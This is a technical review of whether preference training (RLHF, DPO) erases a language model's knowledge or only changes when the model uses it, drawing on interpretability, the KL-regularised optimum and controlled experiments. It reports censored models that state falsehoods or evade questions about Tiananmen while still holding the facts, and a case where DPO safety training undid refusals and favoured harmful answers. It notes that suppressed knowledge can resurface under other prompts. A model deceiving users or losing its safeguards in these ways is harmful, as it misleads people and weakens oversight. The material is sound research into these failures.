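# Does preference training change what a language model knows or only what it attends to?

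## Preference training and four senses in which a model can know something

Preference training uses judgements about answers, usually that one is better than another, to adjust a large language model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. It comes after the model has learned most of what it knows from ordinary text, and developers use it to make models more helpful and less likely to produce harmful content. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

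A preference-trained model often answers questions differently from the model it started as, and sometimes declines questions the earlier model would have answered. Training may have changed the information in the weights, or it may have left that information in place and changed when the model retrieves it and uses it in an answer. The difference matters for claims that a model has forgotten someone's private data or can no longer help with something dangerous.

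### From text prediction to preferences

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it predicts each next token in a very large collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to reduce the prediction error. The result is a base model. Given a question, a base model continues the text as similar texts tend to continue, which may produce an answer or a list of further questions.

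Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. RLHF then trains the model on human preferences. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes how this worked for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Human labellers ranked answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updated the language model's weights to raise the scores. DPO trains directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other, and needs neither a reward model nor new answers. Both methods normally limit how far the model's answers may drift from those of the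 reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training.

These later stages take far less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu reports that OpenAI used 4.9 petaflop/s-days on SFT for its largest InstructGPT models and 60 on reinforcement learning, together less than two per cent of the 3,640 it used to pretrain GPT-3, the base model. Yet labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Since the InstructGPT model was less than a hundredth the size, they probably did not prefer it because it knew more facts. Both comparisons suggest that post-training mostly works with what the model learned in pretraining, but neither proves it, because a short period of training can still overwrite something.

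Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is related to preference training, but its results should be labeled separately because the reward depends on whether an answer is right, which a program can check, rather than on whether anyone likes it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained this way without any SFT, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition. Such a gain may come from a different mechanism than the one that makes a chatbot polite.

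### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Apart from some rescaling, the stream after any layer is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added, so researchers can ask what each component contributed.

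Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head calculates how relevant the other available positions are and brings over a mixture of their contents, weighted by relevance. In this way the word "river" can affect how the model treats "bank" a few words later. The other component is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately and, leaving out constant terms, computes

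MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the vector arriving from the residual stream. Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, both made of learned weights. The product x·kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key. The function σ is fixed and nonlinear, and in the original transformer it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron multiplies vᵢ by the result and adds it to the stream, which makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely.

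Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), using a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They drew 160 keys at random, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key responded to fragments ending in a range of times, and another to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a value vector favoured most matched the actual next token of its key's top fragment in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. Most neurons therefore lacked so simple a description. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's favoured token differed from the favoured token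 of every neuron in it. Researchers still use the key-value view, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), but it does not imply that each fact is stored in a single neuron. Barez and colleagues add that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts.

The formula shows two ways that preference training could stop a model from saying "Paris". Suppose a neuron's value vector v favours "Paris", and x·k is 4 for some prompt, so the neuron adds 4v to the stream. Training might change v, so that the neuron writes something else whenever it is active. Or training might shift the earlier layers a little, so that x·k becomes −1 and the neuron adds nothing, even though k and v are unchanged. We can't tell from the missing answer alone which change took place.

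### How a model recalls a capital city

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, followed prompts such as "The capital of France is" through several models. Their main example is GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. Two attention heads, in layers 9 and 10, attend to "France" and carry it to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. When the researchers decoded the residual stream there into words, the country became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. One MLP strengthened or weakened what individual heads had written, and a deep MLP added a component that turned the stream from "France" towards "Paris", much as a function that returns capitals would.

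An earlier stage takes place at the position of the subject itself. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 prompts each for two larger models, using only facts that the models got right, such as "Beats Music is owned by" followed by "Apple". They found three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs enrich the last token of the subject with many related attributes. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut the share of such attributes by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention components cut it by less than 30%.
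2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position.
3. The last position draws the matching attribute out of the enriched subject. In 68.2% of the prompts for the larger GPT-2 model, an attention update favoured the final answer above all other tokens. An MLP update did so in 31.3%.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes some heads that attend mainly to the relation and promote many answers of the right type, whatever the subject is. For a question about the capital of France, such a head would favour capitals in general, and Paris would rank first only with added contributions tied to France.

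The studies attribute different shares of the last step to attention heads and MLPs, and they cover different models and facts. In all of them, though, attention heads do more than move information. Lv and colleagues found that one of their two heads could map countries to capitals by itself. Geva and colleagues (2023) found that the weights of at least one attention head contained the link between subject and attribute in 30.2% of successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J.

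"Attend" can refer literally to what attention heads do, or loosely to a model's use of whatever information affects its answer. Training could change what a model attends to in the loose sense by silencing MLP neurons, and changing an attention head's weights could damage a stored fact. Whether preference training changes knowledge or attention is a question about the loose sense, so comparing MLP weights with attention weights cannot settle it.

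### Four senses of knowing

Some models decline to discuss an event that they can describe in another setting. The 1989 Tiananmen Square protests are a well-documented case. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) reports that models from Chinese developers often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods about such subjects, yet sometimes answer correctly, which they could hardly do without the knowledge. To say that such a model knows what happened in 1989 can mean four things.

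| Sense | Meaning | When the model declines the question |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | The weights hold the information, whatever text the model is processing | True, if another prompt brings out a correct account |
| Represented | The activations, the numbers computed for this prompt, carry the information | True, if a classifier can read the information off them |
| Used | The information affects the model's decision | True, if changing it in the activations changes the response |
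| Expressed | The information appears in the answer | False |

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) compares the first two senses to the philosophical distinction between dispositional and occurrent belief. A person has the dispositional belief that Paris is in France even while asleep, and the belief is occurrent only when they have it actively in mind. An association in the weights resembles a dispositional belief, and a pattern in the activations resembles an occurrent one.

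The terms "used" and "expressed" need the same care. A model that declines a question about 1989 but answers other history questions must have picked up something about the topic. It therefore uses its recognition that the subject is sensitive, but the date and the course of events may play no part in the decision. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) divides the process into detecting a concept, routing it and generating the output, where routing is the learned step that turns recognised content into a kind of response. When asked about Tiananmen in Chinese, four models all registered that the question was politically sensitive, but one responded with party propaganda, one with a factual answer, one with a fabrication and one with an evasion.

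Models can represent much more than they express, even about harmless facts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) presented pairs of right and wrong answers to a question, such as Paris and London for the capital of France, and measured knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher. External scores used only the probabilities the model gave to tokens, while the internal score came from a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the internal score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

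This gap may date from pretraining. All three models were instruction-tuned, and the comparison did not include their base versions, so it cannot show whether post-training caused the gap.

### A strong and a weak claim

The claim that preference training only changes what a model attends to can mean two things. The stronger version is that training changes only what the model retrieves, leaving its stored knowledge and its distribution of answers (the probability it gives to each possible answer) as they were. Since a preference-trained model gives different probabilities to answers for the same prompt, this can be true only if it means that some other prompt would make the base model give the same answers with the same probabilities. One lost fact, one new fact, or one change in the distribution that no prompt can reproduce would count against the claim.

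The weak form is that most knowledge survives preference training but its use changes. It allows for some losses and additions, so refuting it would take evidence of widespread deletion. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) defend a claim of this kind in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, concluding that DPO left capabilities from pretraining "not removed, but rather bypassed". Under the closely related superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining and mainly a style of answering afterwards.

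Researchers can rarely tell from test scores alone whether a model has lost knowledge or stopped using it. Reinforcement learning lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language tests, and part of the loss, including some in translation, remained after OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the training. A lower translation score could mean that the model had lost some vocabulary or that it had stopped using words it still knew, and researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out which.

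### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. They might collect the activations for a few hundred true and false statements, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about truth. This is evidence that the model represents something, but Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that it does not show whether the model uses that information.

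A probe's accuracy on the prompts used to train it is weak evidence of what a model represents. Frank trained probes to tell politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones in nine models, and they reached 100% accuracy on the training prompts in every model. The same method also reached 100% in telling food from technology, and in most layers of one model it did so even after he shuffled the labels at random. He had only 48 prompts, and each activation in that model had 4,096 numbers, so a linear classifier could fit almost any division of the data. Accuracy on prompts left out of training is more informative. When Frank held out a whole topic at a time, probes trained on the true labels scored between 93.8% and 100% at each model's best layer. With shuffled labels, accuracy on prompts left out of training fell to about 50%, which is chance.

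Even a sound probe can mislead about whether a model uses the information the probe finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations flipped the answer even though probes recovered little. For language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the features a probe for truthful and deceptive statements relied on overlapped only weakly with those to which the model's output was sensitive. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to confirm.

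Activation patching is the most common intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved version. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", that component carries information about the landmark that affects the answer. The prompts share the same language and kind of question, so the test isolates the effect of changing the landmark. The same operation works between two models when one is a further-trained version of the other. Patching activations from a base model into its preference-trained version can show where in the network their differences in behaviour arise.

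Patching activations from a prompt that works into one that does not tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour needs the original activations. If an answer requires two components together, restoring only one has no effect, but breaking either one destroys the answer. If each component is enough alone, restoring either one brings the answer back, and breaking only one has no effect. Models also contain backup components that compensate when another fails, which makes the damaged component look less important than it was. A patching result holds for the difference between the chosen prompts and for similar prompts, so it does not establish that a fact is missing everywhere in the model.

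### Isolating the preference stage

Many studies compare a base model with the released chat model, because those are the two versions that anyone can download. The chat model has been through SFT, preference training and often reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so any of these could explain a difference between the two. Frank's results have this limit, since he tested models as released. His probes for political sensitivity scored 100% on held-out topics in GLM-Z1 and 94.8% in GLM-4, a model of the same design from the same laboratory, and he credits reinforcement learning for reasoning with the sharper encoding in GLM-Z1. But the two models differ in their whole post-training, and each held-out topic had two to eight prompts.

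SFT is a poor stand-in for preference training even when both produce equally good behaviour, so an effect of SFT can't be assumed to be an effect of post-training in general. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial data to the same reward with either SFT or reinforcement learning. After SFT, the models' decisions had largely stopped depending on information that the reward ignored. After reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the decisions depended on that information as much as before.

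To isolate the effect of preference training, we need two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), one from just before that stage and one from just after it. Lee and colleagues had such a pair because they applied DPO directly to the base model GPT-2 medium, without SFT first. This makes the cause of any change clear, but it differs from usual practice, where models have usually been through SFT before preference training. For those models, the right starting point for the comparison is the SFT checkpoint, not the base model.

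## What the training objective rewards and what it leaves alone

RLHF adjusts a model's weights to increase the average reward of its answers minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The distribution of answers that maximizes this quantity has a simple form, which gives a theoretical reason to think that preference training mostly reweights what a model could already say. But the argument assumes ideal training and concerns only the model's outputs.

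### The RLHF objective and its optimum

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) the same probability under the reference model, and r(x, y) the reward model's score. For each prompt, RLHF maximises

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

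KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The divergence is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models, and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence. We call the whole penalty, β times the divergence, the anchor.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the anchor matters. Without it, the best possible model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With it, the best distribution is

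π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. To check that this is the optimum, solve the formula for r(x, y) and substitute the result into J. The terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the model being trained, so J is largest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

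Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and a smaller β gives the evidence more weight. For a given prompt, the optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends only on the reward.

### How DPO follows from the same formula

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula in reverse, to express the reward in terms of the best model:

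r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But the usual model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only the difference between two rewards. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The two Z(x) terms cancel. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training in place of π* and chose its weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair, this gives the DPO loss:

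L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Training starts from the reference model, so both ratios are initially 1 and the loss is log 2. The loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum by different paths, given unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a model able to represent that optimum.

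### Answers with equal rewards keep their odds

Dividing the optimal probability of one answer by that of another removes Z(x):

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] × exp( [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β )

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds are the same as in the reference model for any β.

Suppose that a factual question has four possible answers and that the reward model scores only manners, giving 1 to a polite answer and 0 to a curt one. The formula then gives these probabilities:

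| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and right | 1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Polite and wrong | 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Curt and right | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 7 in a trillion |
| Curt and wrong | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2 in a trillion |

At β = 0.5, the probability of each polite answer is multiplied by exp(2), about 7.4, before division by Z(x). Right answers are still twice as likely as wrong ones among polite answers, and three times as likely among curt ones. The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so the optimum keeps the reference model's odds of right to wrong answers within each style.

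The overall share of right answers nevertheless falls from 70% to 67%, because the reference model's curt answers happened to be right more often than its other answers. A factual accuracy test would show a small drop, even though the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as before within each style.

Exact ties in reward are common when a program checks answers and awards 1 or 0, but rare when a reward model predicts human preferences. Even small differences in reward have large effects when β is small. If labellers prefer one answer to another nine times out of ten, the Bradley–Terry model puts the difference in reward at log 9, and the optimum multiplies the odds between the two answers by 9^(1/β). Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarisation, which makes the factor 81. At their default of 0.1, it is about 3.5 billion. If labellers slightly favour longer or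 more confident answers, the optimum can therefore shift the odds between a right answer and a wrong one by a large factor, even if nobody meant to reward length or confidence.

### Suppressed answers stay possible but may never appear

Because the exponential of a finite number is always positive, the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this as a formal result. Language models give every answer some probability, since the function that turns their final scores into probabilities never outputs exactly zero.

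The KL penalty keeps the optimal policy from reducing any answer's probability to zero. As the probability approaches zero, lowering it further increases the penalty at a rate that grows without limit, which eventually outweighs any gain in reward. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) studies a wide family of penalties and proves that the DPO derivation works only for those whose optima give every answer some probability.

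In the last column of the table, though, the curt right answer has a probability of about 7 in a trillion. A billion sampled answers to that prompt would have less than a 1% chance of including it. A developer could reasonably report that the model never gives this answer, even though the objective has not removed it. But this probability applies to only one prompt, and another might easily bring out the same information.

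The same multiplication can also make a very rare answer almost certain. Suppose that the reference model gives an answer a probability of one in a billion, and that only this answer receives a reward of 1, while all others receive 0. At β = 0.04, the optimum gives it a probability of about 99%. RLHF would be unlikely to find such an answer because it can reward only what the model writes during training, but a DPO dataset can contain answers from any source. So although the optimum always reweights the reference model's answers, the trained model could still confidently state something it would almost never have said before. The formula therefore gives little support to the strong claim that training adds nothing.

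### Why the objective can favour a few answers

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the variety of a model's answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the same optimum in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, but argue that, at the settings developers commonly use, it puts nearly all its probability on a few answers, so even perfect training would reduce variety.

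Part of their argument concerns unequal rewards. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the higher-reward answer becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other. When a rare answer has a higher reward than a common one, β determines which becomes more likely. In one of their examples, the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and the rare one has a reward of 1, and the rare answer becomes more likely once β falls below about 0.13.

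The odds between two equally rewarded answers stay fixed. If one is a thousand times less likely than the other under the reference model, it remains so at every β. A model that already strongly favours one correct answer will keep favouring it over equally rewarded alternatives, and lowering β only makes incorrect answers less likely.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run collapsed to a single digit, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. They then added a bonus for good answers that the base model rarely gave, sized to exactly offset its preference, and many runs produced both digits about equally often. This suggests that the training objective was an important cause of the collapse. But the optimum for the original rewards keeps the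 base model's odds, so any run that settled on 2 had moved away from that optimum, which the objective alone can't explain.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to the reward term and treats the KL penalty only as opposing it. All three accounts are compatible with the formula for the optimum. A large enough β keeps the model's answers close to the reference distribution but lowers the reward. With a small β, minor differences in reward almost entirely determine which answers the model gives. Answers can become very rare in this way without the model losing any of the information behind them.

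### How DPO can lower the probability of preferred answers

The DPO loss depends only on how much the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose their probabilities start at 0.40 and 0.30. Training might move them to 0.80 and 0.04, or to 0.20 and 0.01. In both cases the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's grows by a factor of 15, so the loss is the same. In the second case, however, other answers now hold 79% of the probability.

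Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers. They studied it in a simple setting, using prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement and have single-token answers. They trained three models with a round of SFT on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt at a time. In every run, the preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point.

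Preference training sometimes lowered the probability of the preferred answer without doing harm. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 on average, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". However, when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer, was among the tokens that gained most.

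This happens because of how a model turns its final activations into words. Each token has an output vector, and a token becomes more likely as the activations line up with its vector. DPO pushes the activations along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected one's. Subtracting the vectors for "No" and "Never" cancels the large part they share, and the remainder may point towards "Yes". For longer answers, Razin and colleagues found that displacement was worst when the model's activations for the two answers were similar.

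The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the training pairs whose two answers were most similar prevented this. The model may simply have become more likely to give answers it could already produce, without learning anything dangerous.

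*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts that other researchers have blamed displacement on the initial SFT, limited model capacity or interference between training examples. Displacement doesn't require any of these, since it also appeared in training on a single prompt and in base models without SFT. Several studies have found that DPO tends to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning. Most possible answers to such problems are wrong, so probability that moves away from a correct answer will likely go to a wrong one. A test score can therefore fall without the model losing any mathematical knowledge.

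Pipano and colleagues identify a weakness in the derivation of the DPO loss, which follows from the RLHF objective but also from an objective whose anchor covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside, every answer in the dataset has at most 37% of its reference probability at the second objective's optimum. A low DPO loss is compatible with either optimum, so it does not guarantee that answers outside the dataset keep their odds.

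The guarantee that no answer's probability reaches zero also weakens, because it assumes finite rewards. If one answer in a pair wins every comparison in the data, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the difference in reward grows, so no finite difference minimises it. In practice, training stops while the difference is still finite.

### Models that cannot reach the optimum, and training without an anchor

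Both derivations assume that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. Real models have far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so a change that raises one answer's probability also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of a model with one adjustable number and three possible answers, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Raising the number makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises the number, because people prefer the first. The second answer, the best one, becomes less likely, and the average reward falls below where it started. This happens even with unlimited preference data that contain no mistakes.

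Li and colleagues report that most current recipes for reinforcement learning omit the anchor by setting β to zero. The objective then no longer preserves the odds between equally rewarded answers or keeps answers with a lower reward possible. In the example with four answers, any split of the probability between the two polite ones would be optimal, so a model that always gave the polite wrong answer would get as much reward as one that always gave the polite right one.

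A model trained with β set to zero won't necessarily drift that far, because training begins at the reference model and lasts for a limited number of steps. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping once the model had drifted a chosen distance. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also limits how much the model changes at each step. A model trained without a KL penalty may stay close to its starting point, but then the length and manner of training keep it there, and the formula for the optimum no longer predicts which odds will stay the same.

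### What the objective does not constrain

The RLHF objective, J, depends on the probabilities the model assigns to answers to the training prompts. If none of those prompts is about medieval trade routes, the model could lose everything it knew about them without changing J. Training on other subjects might leave that knowledge intact, but the objective doesn't guarantee that.

Even for the prompts it covers, the objective does not constrain how the network produces its answers. Rewriting the value vector that favours "Paris" and silencing its neuron would give the same J if they led to the same probabilities. Li and colleagues prove a related result about activations. If an invertible matrix stretches or squeezes a layer's activations and the change is undone at the input to the next layer, the network still computes the same function, but a given piece of information may take up a very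 different share of the activation variance.

At the optimum, a network still needs some information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because it must keep right answers ahead by 3 to 1, as the reference model does. The small networks that Li and colleagues trained with an anchor kept using such information, though the objective barely enforces this for suppressed answers. If the model reversed its odds on the two curt answers at β = 0.04, so that wrong led right by 3 to 1, J would fall by less than a trillionth of a unit of reward. RLHF would have almost no chance to correct the error, because it trains on answers that the model writes during training, and the model would almost certainly never write these two.

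## A controlled test of what happens to information the reward ignores

The formula for the optimum does not determine what happens inside a network to information that the reward ignores. This is hard to study in an ordinary chat model because nobody can list everything its reward model ignores. Li and colleagues therefore trained small networks in artificial worlds where they could calculate exactly what the reward ignored. They then looked for the same effects in open language models with up to 4 billion weights.

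### Worlds with a task variable and a nuisance variable

Each world is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. The hidden state combines a task variable and a nuisance variable. In the main world, each variable has three possible values and tends to keep its value from one step to the next. Each token combines a symbol for the task variable, written here as a letter, with a symbol for the nuisance variable, written as a digit, giving six tokens from A1 to C2. The letter matches the task variable 85% of the time, and the digit gives noisy evidence about the nuisance variable.

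The best possible predictor of such a sequence keeps a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) showed that linear regression can recover the belief state from the activations of transformers trained on hidden Markov sequences. The transformers even represented distinctions that make no difference to the next token. Li and colleagues pretrained four-layer transformers until their prediction error was close to the theoretical minimum, and found the belief state in them too.

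In post-training, the model outputs a token at occasional query positions and receives a reward of 1 if the token's letter matches the task variable, whatever the digit. If the task variable is A, then A1 and A2 earn the same reward. The expected reward depends only on the probabilities of A, B and C, so the reward ignores all other information in the belief state.

Some of the information the reward ignores helps predict the next token. Two of the nuisance states emit their own digit 95% of the time, so a model that assigns nearly all its probability to one of them can predict the next digit well. The third state emits either digit equally often. A model that assigns all its probability to the third state gives each digit a probability of one half, and so does a model that splits its probability evenly between the other two. Their predictions differ only after the next digit appears. If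 it is a 1, the model that split its probability should now give further 1s a higher probability, and the other model should not. Li and colleagues call a distinction of this kind next-token-invisible, and the rest of the ignored information next-token-visible.

### Represented, used and taking up space

Li and colleagues asked three questions about the ignored information and gave each answer as a ratio to the pretrained model.

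To check whether the information was still represented, they trained linear probes to recover the nuisance part of the belief state from the activations, then tested the probes on held-out sequences. This measure can understate what remains, because it counts information that survives only in a nonlinear form as lost. They also trained new probes for every model. This mattered because even when training preserved the information, it could rotate the directions that carried it by 20 to 77 degrees. A probe trained on the pretrained model then failed, and an experimenter could have mistaken that failure for erasure.

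*Does the decision use it?* Here they generated 16,384 pairs of token sequences with the same letters but independently drawn digits. Both members of a pair, which Li and colleagues call twins, imply the same probabilities for A, B and C. If the model responds differently to them at the query, the nuisance information must have caused the difference. With ℓ(h) for the list of log-probabilities that the model gives its possible answers after history h, minus their mean, use is

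U = average of ‖ℓ(h) − ℓ(h′)‖ over twins h and h′

divided by the same quantity for the pretrained model. Changing the input in this way avoids a problem with activation patching. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that in a language model reading hidden Markov sequences, probes recovered the belief state from the first few layers, yet patching there failed to have the expected effect. The model may not have used those early representations. But Li and colleagues found that layers and positions left untouched can undo a patch, so a failed patch is weaker evidence than an unchanged response to a changed input.

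The variance measure is the share of the variation in activations across inputs that follows the nuisance information.

The three answers together define the possible fates of the information:

| Fate | Represented | Used | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Falls | Falls, since nothing is left to use | Falls |
| Rerouted | Stays | Falls | May change |
| Rescaled | Stays | Stays | Falls |

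### Results for each kind of training

The table gives results for transformers in the main world, as ratios to the pretrained model's. Ordinary training lasted 5,000 steps. "RL" covers several reinforcement learning algorithms, with an anchor of strength β.

| Training | Visible part represented | Invisible part represented | Used | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
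| RL, β = 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.37–0.41 |
| RL, β = 0.04, and DPO | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| RL without an anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| SFT | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| SFT, long training with weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| RL, β = 0.04, long training with weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

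With an anchor, the networks behaved as the formula for the optimum predicts. Suppose the pretrained model favours A1 over A2 by 3 to 1 after a run of 1s, and A2 over A1 by 3 to 1 after a run of 2s. Both answers earn the same reward, so the optimum keeps both sets of odds, which requires the model to keep using the digits. Li and colleagues compared the trained models' log-odds between tied answers with the reference model's. A slope of 1 means no change, and the slope was between 0.93 and 1.02 for DPO and for every anchor of at least 0.04. The slope covers only the letter that the model favours, whereas U also covers answers that training had made very rare. The objective does little to preserve the odds between rare answers, which may explain why use fell somewhat further than the slope.

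The anchored optimum also explains why the ignored information's share of the variance shrinks. Training widens the gaps in log-probability between A, B and C in proportion to 1/β but leaves the gaps between A1 and A2 unchanged, so the ignored information makes up less of a larger total. In the main world, its share of the variance in the optimal log-probabilities falls from 0.30 without any reward to 0.003 at β = 0.04.

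In one comparison, the visible part of the information was 0.98 times as decodable after SFT as before, but the model's use of it had fallen to 0.15 of the original level. The model still responded to the digits when it predicted ordinary tokens, at 0.56 of the original strength, so it had mainly stopped using them for the decision. The size of the reward can't explain why SFT differed from reinforcement learning, because the SFT model earned an average reward of 0.693 and the reinforcement learning model trained with β = 1, which used the information as much as before, earned 0.691.

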